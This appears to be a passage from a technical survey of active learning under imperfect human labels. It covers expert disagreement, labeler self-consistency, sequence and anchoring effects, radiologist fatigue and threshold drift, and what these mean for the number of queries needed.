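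Learned preference models can add their own errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested such models on pairs of responses that isolate features such as length, and the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

Experts can disagree widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to mental health prompts on eight five-point scales. They first attended a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Even so, the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed more about responses on suicide than about those on attention deficit disorder.

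The raters disagreed most about whether a response was clear about the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist, rater C, gave 92% of the responses a 2 and later explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Rater A, who accepted a referral to professional help as enough, gave ratings from 3 to 5. If a score of 3 counted as acceptable, the two would give opposite binary labels on at least 92% of the responses, whereas the two groups in the grading example disagreed on only 20%.

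Krippendorff's alpha on this scale was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as structured disagreement worse than chance. Raters can produce a negative value just by using different parts of a scale, so it doesn't show that the psychiatrists ranked the responses in opposite orders. Rater C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that rater A scored as 4, but this adds little because C gave nearly everything a 2. The interviews are stronger evidence of structured disagreement, since each psychiatrist described a coherent standard. Training and shared instructions therefore don't guarantee a common threshold, though three people are too few to show how common such splits are.

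### Disagreement as noise or as signal

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement between labelers as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or other mistakes, and as signal when the task requires them to draw on their own beliefs and experiences. Projects can reduce the noise by fixing the procedure, but disagreement that comes from beliefs and experiences remains even if everyone works carefully.

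Researchers who treat disagreement as noise try to recover a single correct label through repeated labeling, reliability weights or the removal of doubtful items. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) places Beigman and Beigman Klebanov's work in this group. A recent example is *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), which estimates noise of up to nearly 50% in public preference datasets. The repeated checks of Amazon reviews showed that carelessness can look like deep disagreement, and annotators do withdraw some of their own labels. But an estimate near 50% could also result from careful annotators having different preferences.

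On the other view, combining the labels destroys information. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that aggregation determines which acceptable interpretations a model can still learn, and it cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) adds that training on aggregated labels rewards a model equally for a decisive choice whether or not people agreed. The average of the psychiatrists' ratings, for example, matches none of their clinical standards. However, treating every minority answer as a valid perspective also preserves accidental errors.

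Gruber and colleagues criticize work that assumes all variation between labelers is noise and work that assumes all of it is meaningful. VariErr contains both noise and meaningful variation, so neither assumption can hold for every label. Gruber and colleagues also point out that people use circular reasoning to decide between the two. They infer that a task is subjective because labelers disagree, then explain the disagreement by saying that the task is subjective.

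Treating disagreement between labelers as signal changes what an active learner should look for. Gruber and colleagues list three conventional assumptions: each input has one true label, the labeler supplies it without noise, and every label costs the same. If the first assumption is false, the learner should predict the distribution of answers, and its evaluation should compare distributions. The learner also has to choose which person to ask, and may need several answers for the same input.

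Uncertainty sampling, a common query strategy, selects the inputs whose labels the model is least certain about. This can fail when labelers disagree. If people split evenly on an input, an accurate model remains uncertain about it no matter how many labels it receives, so the strategy keeps selecting similar inputs. Gruber and colleagues discuss an alternative that first predicts how much people will disagree, then queries the inputs where this prediction differs most from the model's own uncertainty.

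The same mistake also counts differently under the two positions. Under excess error, a wrong label on an evenly split input adds nothing. If the goal is instead to estimate η to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, evenly split inputs need the most labels, about 96 independent answers each, compared with about 35 when η is 0.9.

Selective sampling can still save some labels after this change. In the population with two thresholds, about 14 chosen labels describe both groups to within 0.01, while random labeling would take about 100 labels per group. This requires knowing each person's group and people being consistent. Gruber and colleagues present a conceptual framework but do not implement it, so they do not measure how many labels it would save on real data.

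### Paying for a trusted labeler

If people accept one source as correct, a learner can use it to correct a cheaper, biased one. In *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015) give the example of medical images labeled by either a physician or a medical resident. The physician's labels define the target. The resident's errors may follow any pattern, and the aim is to query the physician as few times as possible.

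An obvious approach is to train a second classifier, the difference classifier, to predict where the resident and the physician disagree. The learner asks the physician to label those inputs and the resident to label the rest. Wherever the difference classifier misses a disagreement, the resident's wrong labels enter the training data as if they were correct, so the learner can converge on the wrong rule however many labels it collects.

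Zhang and Chaudhuri repair this by making missed disagreements rare, even if the physician has to answer some unnecessary queries. Their algorithm proceeds in rounds:

1. Halve the target excess error.
2. Sample inputs from the region where the remaining candidate rules disagree, and ask both labelers about them.
3. Among the difference classifiers that miss very few disagreements in this sample, choose the one that would send the fewest inputs to the physician. The permitted number of misses shrinks with the target.
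4. Draw new inputs. Outside the region, use the label on which all candidates agree. Inside it, ask the physician where the difference classifier predicts a disagreement, and the resident elsewhere.
5. Use these labels to narrow the set of candidates.

Training the difference classifier only inside the region saves labels, because mistakes elsewhere can't affect the result. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of physician queries in the last round is about

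d(2ν + ε)(a + ε)/ε² + d′p/ε.

The first term is the number of labels needed to learn the target rule, and the second is the number needed to learn where the resident differs. Here p is the share of inputs in the region of disagreement, a is the share the learner must send to the physician, and d and d′ are the VC dimensions of the two classes. For thresholds with uniform inputs, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, p is about 0.42. If the difference classifiers are intervals, d′ is 2.

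| Share of the region sent to the physician | Learning the target | Learning the difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 | 84 | about 190 |
| 50% | 460 | 84 | about 550 |
| 100% | 900 | 84 | about 990 |
| Physician alone | 880 | 0 | about 880 |

A resident whose errors are rare and predictable saves most of the physician's time, while one who is unreliable throughout the region slightly increases the number of labels the physician must provide. As ε shrinks, the first term grows as 1/ε² and the second only as 1/ε, so learning the difference takes a smaller share of the total labels. These figures show how the number of labels scales and can't be used to plan how many to collect. With the published constants, the difference classifier alone would need tens of millions of physician labels in this example.

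This method has difficulty with a wrong threshold. If the physician uses 0.50 and the resident 0.55, they disagree only between those points, next to the correct boundary. Early on, the region is wide and the resident's labels are mostly usable. Once the region extends less than 0.05 to either side of 0.50, the resident is wrong about everything in it above 0.50, and the physician must label about half of it. If the resident errs on both sides of the boundary, the later rounds of Zhang and Chaudhuri's method need about as many physician labels as ordinary active learning. They note that the method does poorly when the resident's errors are random, because it was designed for bias.

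The method needs a trusted labeler whose answers count as correct, and Gruber and colleagues observe that it still assumes a single true label for each input. With the three psychiatrists, choosing whom to trust would settle most of the disputed ratings in advance. Zhang and Chaudhuri analyze a compromise whose target is a mixture of the weak labeler's answers, with weight w, and the trusted labeler's, with weight 1 − w. This reduces the number of trusted labels to roughly 1 − w times the original number, but someone still has to choose w.

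*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) describes a similar pair for preference data. A language model provides one set of labels, and people provide the reference labels. Bias means any difference between the model's preference probabilities and theirs. People therefore count as unbiased even if they favor long answers, in which case a model that judged the same answers without regard to length would be biased.

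## Fatigue, drift and repeated mistakes

The fourth premise, that answers are independent draws from a probability that does not change, combines three assumptions: a labeler who sees the same input again answers independently of the earlier answer, answers about different inputs don't influence one another, and the label probability η(x) stays the same from the first query to the last. People violate all three, and depending on the violation, the learner may need only a few extra labels or may learn the wrong rule.

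### Asking the same question again

Suppose a labeler errs 20% of the time and the learner takes the majority of nine answers about the same input. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time. If they are persistent, so that the labeler makes the same mistake whenever the input returns, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. A binary search with seven queries, each decided this way, makes at least one mistake 13% of the time with independent errors and 79% of the time with persistent ones. Repeating a query until one answer passes a statistical test, as Frazier and colleagues do, doesn't help with persistent errors, because a wrong answer given every time passes easily.

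Most labelers probably make both kinds of error, and asking every question twice shows how much of each. With two possible labels and a 20% error rate, a labeler whose errors are all independent changes 32% of their answers (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and one whose errors are all persistent changes none. The table applies to a labeler who holds a fixed wrong opinion on some inputs and slips equally often on all inputs.

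| Answers that change on a second asking | Inputs with a persistent error | Majority of nine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0% | 2% |
| 20% | 11% | 11% |
| 10% | 16% | 16% |
| 0% | 20% | 20% |

For a given error rate, repeating a question is less useful when the labeler is more consistent, though projects usually treat consistency as a sign of quality.

A learner can often get around persistent errors by asking about nine similar inputs instead of asking about one input nine times. If the persistent errors fall independently on neighboring inputs, the majority is again wrong only 2% of the time. Hanneke and Yang's learner works this way, so their bounds cover such errors. The learner needs more inputs but no more labels. In a pool of 1,000 evenly spaced inputs, nine neighbors span about 1% of the interval, so voting among them can't locate a threshold much more precisely than that. Voting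 also doesn't help when a labeler misjudges a whole type of input, because the neighbors' labels are wrong too.

### How often people contradict themselves

Few researchers check how often annotators agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported it. They then had 16 crowd workers label 50 items in each of four tasks and label the same items again two weeks later. The workers repeated their earlier label 74.2% of the time. By task, the rate ranged from 69.2% for the sentiment of a text to 80.5% for whether a phrase refers to something. Every worker fell between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few careless people don't explain the result. An earlier study of hate speech labels by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran found a rate of 74.5% over a similar interval.

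For offensive language, a task with two labels, workers agreed with themselves 74.4% of the time and with each other 68.3% of the time. The two figures would be equal if everyone had the same label probability for an item and drew a fresh answer each time. Changes within individuals could therefore account for about four-fifths of the disagreement between them. This suggests that repeating questions could help, because many of these answers were not fixed opinions. However, Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary text. Workers may also have really changed their minds over the two weeks, and asking nine times in one afternoon wouldn't average that out.

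Other annotators have been far more consistent. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes an expert who labeled the syntax of medieval Latin documents, in which the same formulas recur. Weeks or months later, without a record of the earlier decisions, the expert repeated them 99.3% to 100% of the time, depending on the kind of label. The author treats this as an upper bound, since formulas are the easiest text to label consistently. Almost all the errors that remain in such data are persistent, so asking again would reveal almost none of them. Between these extremes, a team of five that labeled toxic text for *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) averaged 86% to 91% consistency, depending on the format, though the team was too small to support statistical conclusions.

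How consistent annotators appear also depends on how consistency is measured. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two texts on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating fell within one point of the original. By that standard, changing a 3 to a 4 counts as consistent, but if the ratings were converted to yes or no with a cutoff between 3 and 4, the same change would reverse the answer.

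The interval between the two questions also affects the result. In most of the papers that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed, annotators saw the repeated items within the same session, when they may remember their earlier answers. Two of the papers varied the interval, and in both, consistency fell as it grew. Repeated answers are therefore not quite the independent draws that the theory assumes, because an annotator may remember the first answer if asked again at once, or may have changed their mind if asked a month later.

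Even when a labeler's answers change, neighboring answers may change together. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as exchange or return. The reader did this three times per myth, five weeks to ten months apart. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between readings was 0.47 to 0.73 for the segment boundaries and 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels.

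The changed labels followed a pattern in two of the myths. The reader assigned much the same functions each time but began them one step earlier or later. These shifts occurred about twice as often as expected by chance, and a vote among adjacent passages would not cancel them. The evidence comes from a single reader, who had also devised the labels, and Shvets designed the test after noticing the pattern.

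### Answers that depend on the previous one

A labeler's last answer can influence the next one even when the two items are unrelated. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for this effect in existing crowd data by predicting each label from an expert's label for the same item and the worker's previous label. Any weight on the previous label then reflects mistakes that depend on the order of the items.

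In two tasks with two possible answers, workers tended not to give the same answer twice in a row. If an item had a 50% chance of getting a particular answer when the worker's previous answer was the opposite, the chance was lower when the previous answer was the same. It was 36% when workers judged which of two events happened first, even among workers who were at least 60% accurate, and 46% when they judged whether one sentence follows from another.

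One possible explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a short run should look like the long-run average, so a "yes" is due after several "no" answers. Mathur and colleagues cite 2016 work by Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue, who found evidence of it outside crowd work, in the decisions of asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires.

When crowd workers rated machine translations on a 100-point scale, they instead scored a translation 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good one than after a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the sentences in the same order and made the same mistake. Among good workers, the effect shrank by about two-thirds between the first and last third of the task, which looks like practice rather than fatigue. Good workers showed no significant effect when rating the emotion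 in news headlines, perhaps because they gave six other ratings before scoring the same emotion in the next headline.

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker the items in a separate random order, so that these mistakes average out. A selective sampler can't fully follow this advice, because its next query depends on the last answer. It could request labels in shuffled batches, but it would then adapt less often.

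A selective sampling algorithm's queries become more alike as it closes in on the decision boundary, and laboratory work suggests that seeing similar items in succession can bias people's judgments. In *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021) showed 13 radiologists a series of artificial shapes, each embedded in a real mammogram for half a second. After each one, the radiologist adjusted a second shape until it matched. On average, their responses were pulled 13% of the way toward the previous shape. The pull occurred only between similar shapes that appeared near each other, and it lasted for one or two images, or a little over ten seconds. Eleven students showed a similar effect. *Serial Dependence in Dermatological Judgments* describes the mechanism as useful in ordinary life, where an object seen a moment ago is usually still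 there, but harmful when images arrive in random order.

The same pull would cause mistakes in a binary search, where the previous query lies at one end of the remaining interval and the new query in the middle. If the labeler perceives the new input 13% closer to the previous one, the answer is wrong whenever the threshold falls in the 13% of the stretch between them nearest the new query. That is 6.5% of the interval, so six such queries produce at least one mistake about a third of the time. Each mistake is small, because it happens only when the query is already close to the threshold. A mistake on the second query can make the rule wrong on at most 3.25% of inputs, and this limit halves with every query after that.

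This calculation applies a laboratory measurement made with artificial shapes at every distance, so it only roughly estimates the size of the problem. A labeler who spends a minute on each input may not show the effect at all. A learner could also alternate between two unrelated searches, which would separate similar queries without requiring extra labels.

Influences that last a whole session make estimates less precise than brief ones do. In interviews for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), one worker said they might not mark a tweet as hate speech on a day when the world seemed too sensitive. Another had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes when labeling such material. If each answer has a correlation of 0.1 with the one before and the correlation fades quickly after that, 100 answers estimate an average about as precisely as 82 independent ones.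 If a shared mood gives every pair of answers in the session a correlation of 0.1, 100 answers are equivalent to only about 9 independent ones, and no number of answers is equivalent to more than 10. It is then much better to spread the queries over several days or several people.

The order of questions on a form can have a similar effect. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, reported in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The label probability therefore depends on the form, but it stays stable unless the project changes forms halfway through, which causes a sudden drift.

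### Fatigue late in a search

An active learner typically explores all regions of the input space first and fine-tunes the decision boundary later, as Calma, Reitmaier and colleagues (2015) describe in *A New Vision of Collaborative Active Learning*. Binary search requires this order because the answers to the coarse queries determine where to make the fine ones. The hardest queries therefore come last, when a labeler who tires is most fatigued.

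Suppose fatigue doubles the blur in a labeler's perception from σ = 0.05 to 0.1. At a distance of 0.25 from the threshold, the error rate rises from almost zero to 0.6%. At a distance of 0.01, the label margin falls from 0.16 to 0.08, so finding the more probable answer takes about 160 queries instead of 40. A late mistake in a binary search moves the boundary less than an early one, which limits the damage. But choosing queries saves the most labels late in the search, when the remaining error in the boundary is small, and fatigue increases the number of queries needed to achieve those savings.

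Studies of radiologists provide the best evidence on whether experts tire in this way. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reviews experiments by Elizabeth Krupinski and others, along with studies of ordinary clinical work. Several use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader finds a random abnormal case more suspicious than a random normal one.

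| Setting | Readers | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, bone fractures | 40 | Before and after a day's work | AUC 0.885, then 0.852 |
| Laboratory, lung nodules | 44 | Before and after a day's work | Trainees 79%, then 75%; no difference for specialists |
| Laboratory, major fractures | 40 | 20 tired, 20 rested | AUC 0.945 and 0.944 |
| Laboratory, bone images | 12 | Daytime and after a night shift | AUC 0.926 and 0.806 |
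| Clinic, trainees on long shifts | 10 | Earlier hours and last two hours | Major discrepancies 1%, then 2% |

In these experiments, a day's work has a modest effect, mainly on less experienced readers. A night without sleep has a large effect, though only 12 people took part in that experiment. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers also took longer to first look at a fracture when they worked late in the day.

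Other results are mixed. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* notes that research from the 1970s and 1980s had conflicting results on whether readers miss more lung nodules late in the day. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found no significant increase in errors on evening or night shifts. But Taylor-Phillips and Stinton cite a study of almost three million examinations that linked longer shifts and heavier workloads to more major discrepancies.

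Laboratory experiments can also confound fatigue with difficulty. According to *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, readers in Krupinski's fracture experiment saw 30 easier cases first and 30 harder ones afterward. This order rules out measuring a decline within a session, though it doesn't affect the comparison between morning and evening. Measuring fatigue from a selective sampler's own labels would pose the same problem, since its questions also get harder as it goes.

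### When the labeler's threshold moves

Experts can change how they label cases over a session without becoming less able to tell the two classes apart. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analyzed how 360 experts read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in English breast screening. Two experts independently read each woman's images and decided whether to recall her for further tests. Over 200 cases without a break of at least 20 minutes, the share of cancers they caught did not detectably fall. The share of women they recalled fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

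The experts' ability to separate cancers from healthy tissue stayed about the same, but they became less willing to recall women. If suspicion were normally distributed across women, the fall in the recall rate would correspond to raising their recall threshold by about one-sixth of a standard deviation. A short break partly reversed the shift, and a night away reversed more of it.

Readers chose their own breaks, so the comparison wasn't randomized, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could rule out the most obvious alternative explanations. In one arm of the trial that supplied the data, the two experts read each batch in opposite orders, and recall fell over the session for both, so the decline didn't come from placing more suspicious cases first. It also appeared within every session length, so it wasn't a difference between readers who take many breaks and those who take few. The trial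 had tested whether reading in opposite orders would catch more cancers and found no difference.

Smaller and earlier datasets show a change in the same direction. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) reported that seven readers at one English center recalled more women for further tests in the first 10 cases after a break than in the next 10. In Norway, across 148 radiologists and 610,104 women, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases. Detected cancers fell too, by 5%, so the same kind of drift may do more harm when the starting threshold is different.

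A moving threshold is a worse problem for a learner than a rising rate of slips. A learner that picks cases at random would see few affected ones, because the early and late recall rates differ by only 1.4 percentage points. But a selective sampler that queries near the boundary would ask mostly about women whose label depends on when the expert sees them.

### What it costs to drop the assumption

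*A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) lets the distribution of a labeler's answers depend on the time as well as the query. This notation can describe any kind of fatigue or drift. The number of labels needed depends on the kind, and the threshold problem shows how much it varies.

Handling accuracy that varies over time takes a modest number of extra labels, as long as the threshold stays fixed. The guarantee for Burnashev and Zigangirov's version of bisection follows from the progress expected at each answer, so it still holds if the flip rate changes from query to query, provided the chance of a mistake never exceeds the cap β, regardless of earlier queries and answers. If a labeler errs 5% of the time when fresh and 20% when tired, the learner can set β to 0.2. Reaching an excess error of 0.01 then takes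 101 labels, compared with 32 if the labeler never tired.

If the threshold drifts, the learner has to keep querying labels indefinitely. Suppose the labeler makes no random errors, but the threshold may move up or down by as much as 0.0001 with each input that arrives. The learner wants to keep it inside an interval no wider than 0.02. Each query at the midpoint halves the interval to 0.01, which then widens by 0.0002 per input, so the learner has to query again after 50 inputs. It therefore needs 200 queries per 10,000 inputs for as long as the stream lasts, while a fixed threshold would take about 6 in total. Choosing queries still saves many labels, because a learner that relied on labels for randomly drawn inputs would do slightly worse even if every input were labeled.

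When a labeler's threshold drifts, noise near the boundary limits precision even if the learner collects more labels. With a blur of σ = 0.1, the learner can locate a fixed threshold to within about 0.1/√N from N chosen answers, ignoring constants. If the threshold moves by 0.0001 per answer, it moves by 0.0001 × N while the learner collects them. The two errors are equal at N = 100, where both are 0.01. Answers older than the last 100 add more error than they remove, so the learner has to discard them and can't get much closer than 0.01.

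Methods that assume a fixed label probability can miss drift. SAGE stops querying an input once its estimate clearly favors one label, so if the label probability changes later, it collects no new labels that could correct the estimate. One of the crowd workers interviewed about hate speech said that some posts might count as hate speech now but might not have ten years ago. A selective sampler that had stopped querying those posts early would keep applying the old standard.

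A learner should adapt to a change in a labeler's answers only if the correct answers have changed too, as when the meaning of hate speech shifts. If a radiologist becomes less willing to recall patients for more tests after reading 200 mammograms, the patients haven't changed, and a learner that adapts will copy the drift. These two kinds of change look the same in the labels, so a project needs some inputs whose correct labels are already known, or old inputs that labelers can be asked about again.

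Random checks would need about 2,900 early cases and 2,900 late ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in recall from 4.66% to 3.24% at the usual 5% significance level. Repeating borderline cases would probably take far fewer, since those are the ones whose answers change. But a reader who saw a memorable case an hour earlier may repeat the first answer.

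## How selecting the queries changes the errors

The fifth premise is that selecting an input for a query doesn't change how the labeler errs on it. A selective sampler usually collects a larger share of wrong labels than random labeling does, but that alone doesn't violate the premise, because the learner may be asking about harder inputs, on which people would err as often in any order. The premise fails if people answer differently because of what the learner shows them, such as a long run of borderline cases, an artificial image or the model's own guess.

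### Selection and reaction

Selection raises the observed error rate by sending people more hard inputs. Reaction changes the label probability η(x) itself. To separate them, let r(x) be the labeler's error rate on x when x arrives among randomly drawn inputs, and r′(x) the error rate when x arrives among the learner's queries. The error rate on the queries is then the sum of three terms:

- the error rate on random inputs
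- selection: the average of r over the queries, minus its average over random inputs
- reaction: the average of r′ − r over the queries.

Suppose a tenth of all inputs are hard, and a labeler errs on 30% of the hard ones and 2% of the rest. The error rate on random inputs is 4.8%. If 80% of the learner's queries are hard, selection alone raises the rate to 24.4%. If the labeler actually errs on 30% of all the queries, the labeler's reaction to the queries accounts for the remaining 5.6 percentage points.

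The bounds for Tsybakov noise already include the extra labels that selection requires, because they assume that the learner queries where the label margin is small. Most don't cover labelers' reactions to selection, since they use the same η for chosen and random inputs. The bound for Burnashev and Zigangirov's version of bisection is an exception, because it holds even if the error rate changes, as long as the rate stays below the cap β.

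Comparing the error rate on queries with the rate on a random sample mixes the two effects. A cleaner test would give two similar groups of people the same inputs, showing them to one group in the learner's order and to the other scattered among ordinary inputs. Any difference between the groups' error rates on those inputs would be due to reaction.

### Blurs between digits

The best-known failure with human labelers involved artificial queries. In 1992, Eric Baum and Kevin Lang reported trying to teach a neural network to recognize handwritten digits by letting the algorithm construct its own images for people to label. According to *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997), a typical query was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were so inconsistent that the attempt failed.

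In earlier tests, Baum and Lang took the labels from a target network, which can label any input. On the larger problems, ordinary training fitted only 90% of the training data after 150 hours. Query learning did much better, but it failed when people replaced the network as the labeler.

People answered the actual queries in the digit experiment, but their inconsistency isn't clear evidence that they were reacting to the selection. Anyone may have to guess at a blur between two digits, whenever they see it. Angluin and colleagues add that, according to studies in cognitive psychology, people are typically inconsistent about the exact boundary of a concept.

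The usual noise conditions allow this failure because they restrict the labels only on inputs that occur, and a blur that no one would write has probability zero. A person who reads every real digit correctly satisfies Massart's condition with β = 0, but may still be useless to an algorithm that queries blurs.

Artificial queries remain attractive in theory because they can save far more labels than real ones. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, compare the two for noiseless halfspaces in two dimensions. The number of labels needed grows as 1/ε in the worst case if the learner must pick from a pool, but only as log(1/ε) if it can construct any point. Random labeling and binary search differ by the same amount when the learner is looking for a threshold.

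The gap arises because a learner limited to the pool may have to query nearly every point to find the one that the line cuts off, as with Dasgupta's tiny arcs on a circle. A learner that can also query points off the circle can search for the line directly. The exponential saving therefore depends on people labeling points that, as Wang and Dughmi acknowledge, may be unnatural or hard to interpret.

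### Asking people to mark the boundary

Image generators can now produce more recognizable intermediate images than the blurs of 1992. Huijser and van Gemert (2017), in *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, used one to change the question as well as the image. Their method works as follows:

1. Pick the real image about which the current model is least certain.
2. Draw a line through it, perpendicular to the model's current boundary, in the generator's internal space.
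3. Generate a row of images along the line, so that a 0 gradually becomes an 8, for example.
4. Ask a person to mark where the class changes.

Ten people marked the same ten rows for each of three tasks. They could report that they saw no change, which happened on 8 of the 30 rows. In a separate test, a person answered an active learner's first ten queries both by marking rows and by the usual method of labeling single images. The table compares the single-image labels with those from a simulated labeler, a support vector machine (SVM) trained on all the true labels. Accuracy is the average over the ten queries.

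| Task | Rows with no visible change | Spread of the marks | Accuracy, simulated labeler | Accuracy, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0 or 8 | 2 of 10 | 4 images | 89% | 85% |
| House-number 0 or 8 | 1 of 10 | 1 image | 63% | 57% |
| Shoe or handbag | 5 of 10 | 9 images | 87% | 81% |

The learner did 4 to 6 percentage points worse with a person than with the simulation. Huijser and van Gemert attribute this to the learner and the simulated labeler both being SVMs, which made the simulated labeler a perfect fit. The second premise therefore held by construction in the simulation, because the learner's class contained the labeler's rule. The gap could also include effects of selection and reaction, which the experiment can't separate.

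The test with a person also didn't include randomly chosen images, so it doesn't measure whether choosing queries reduced the number of human labels needed. With the simulated labeler, choosing uncertain images instead of random ones raised average accuracy over 150 queries by only 1.2 to 1.8 points. The two comparisons cover different numbers of queries, but they suggest that who answers can matter more than which images the learner picks.

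When a person marked the boundary, average accuracy was 1 to 3 points higher than with ordinary labels, but the gain was significant only for handwritten digits. In simulations, the advantage disappeared in both digit tasks when Huijser and van Gemert shifted the marks at random by about four images. People's marks on handwritten digits typically strayed from the average by the same amount.

### Expertise and the clock

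*How well does active learning actually work?* (Baldridge and Palmer, 2009) reports one of the few studies that timed people as they answered a learner's queries. The task was language documentation, in which linguists record and annotate languages. The study varied how the learner picked examples and whether a classifier suggested labels.

In one study, the best way to select examples depended on the annotator. The expert did best when the learner chose uncertain examples, and gained little from suggestions. The non-expert did best with random examples and suggestions. A single label probability η(x) for all labelers cannot represent this difference, and neither can a simulation that uses the true label for every annotator.

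Selection could explain the result if the non-expert was close to guessing on uncertain examples or took longer to label them. Reaction could also explain it if the non-expert learned the language from random examples but not from difficult ones. With so few annotators, the effect of expertise is also hard to separate from other differences between them.

Selecting queries can reduce the number of labels needed but increase the total labeling time. For example, 600 selected queries at 20 seconds each would take 200 minutes to label, while 1,000 random queries at 10 seconds each would take 167. Herde and colleagues give a similar example from biomedical screening, where the time to judge an article depends on its length, its complexity and the reader.

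### Showing the labeler a guess

Many annotation projects show people a model's prediction and ask them to correct it, which is usually faster than labeling from scratch. The prediction can also directly influence their answers. People's judgments tend to drift toward a value they have been shown, which psychologists call anchoring.

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested this with people who marked the grammatical structure of English sentences. Annotators who edited a parser's output produced lower-quality annotations than those who worked without it. The edited annotations also made parsers look more accurate than they were, because the test labels retained some of the parser's mistakes. No active learner selected the sentences, so the result is clear evidence of reaction: the difference came from what was on the screen rather than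 from harder inputs.

In a selective sampler, anchoring can protect the model's own mistakes. Take the labeler with a blurred percept, whose blur σ is 0.1, and suppose they copy the displayed guess with probability c and otherwise judge for themselves. Between the true threshold and the model's threshold, the guess is wrong. At a distance d from the true threshold, the labeler gives the right answer with probability

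(1 − c)·Φ(d/σ).

If c = 0.3, this falls below 1/2 whenever d is less than about 0.057. If a model's threshold is off by 0.05, most answers would then confirm its mistake, however many labels it collected. With c = 0.1, this happens only when d is less than about 0.014. Even a small amount of copying matters near the boundary, where the labeler's own judgment is barely better than chance and a selective sampler makes most of its queries.

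Hiding the guess until the person has answered removes this effect but loses the time that suggestions save. A project that keeps the suggestions can at least collect its test labels from people who never saw them.

### Tests with stored answers

Most active learning experiments, like the tests of Active Cover, take their answers from datasets that already have labels. No person answers the queries, so these experiments can't test the fifth premise.

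*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti et al., 2021) tested active learning on questions about pictures and found that it mostly failed to beat random selection. The methods preferred groups of examples that the models couldn't learn, such as questions that require reading text in the picture or outside knowledge. Performance improved when the researchers removed those examples from the pool. People might label such examples correctly, so a low error rate among labelers wouldn't have prevented this problem.

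David Lowell, Zachary Lipton and Byron Wallace found in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2019) that examples chosen for one model didn't consistently train its successor better than random examples did. Labels usually outlast the model they were collected for, so a reduction in labeling measured on the first model may overstate the benefit to the project.

Katerina Margatina and Nikolaos Aletras argue in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) that simulations may also understate the benefit of active learning. Researchers have usually filtered and cleaned public datasets, so the pool contains less of the redundant or useless material that a good selection method would avoid. Stored answers therefore bias the results in both directions, because they make the labeler look better than a live one but may leave the learner less to gain.

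### Labelers who err where the model is uncertain

Other simulations, also run without human labelers, add errors meant to resemble human ones. In 2010, Jun Du and Charles Ling introduced a "human-like" noisy labeler that is more likely to err on inputs with high uncertainty.

Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, use this idea to decide who should label each input. In their model, the chance of a wrong label falls as the labeler's accuracy increases and rises with the entropy of the classifier's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. Their method, OLAS, chooses inputs and assigns each one to a single labeler to keep the largest error probability low. As a result, the inputs the classifier is least certain about tend to go to the most accurate labelers.

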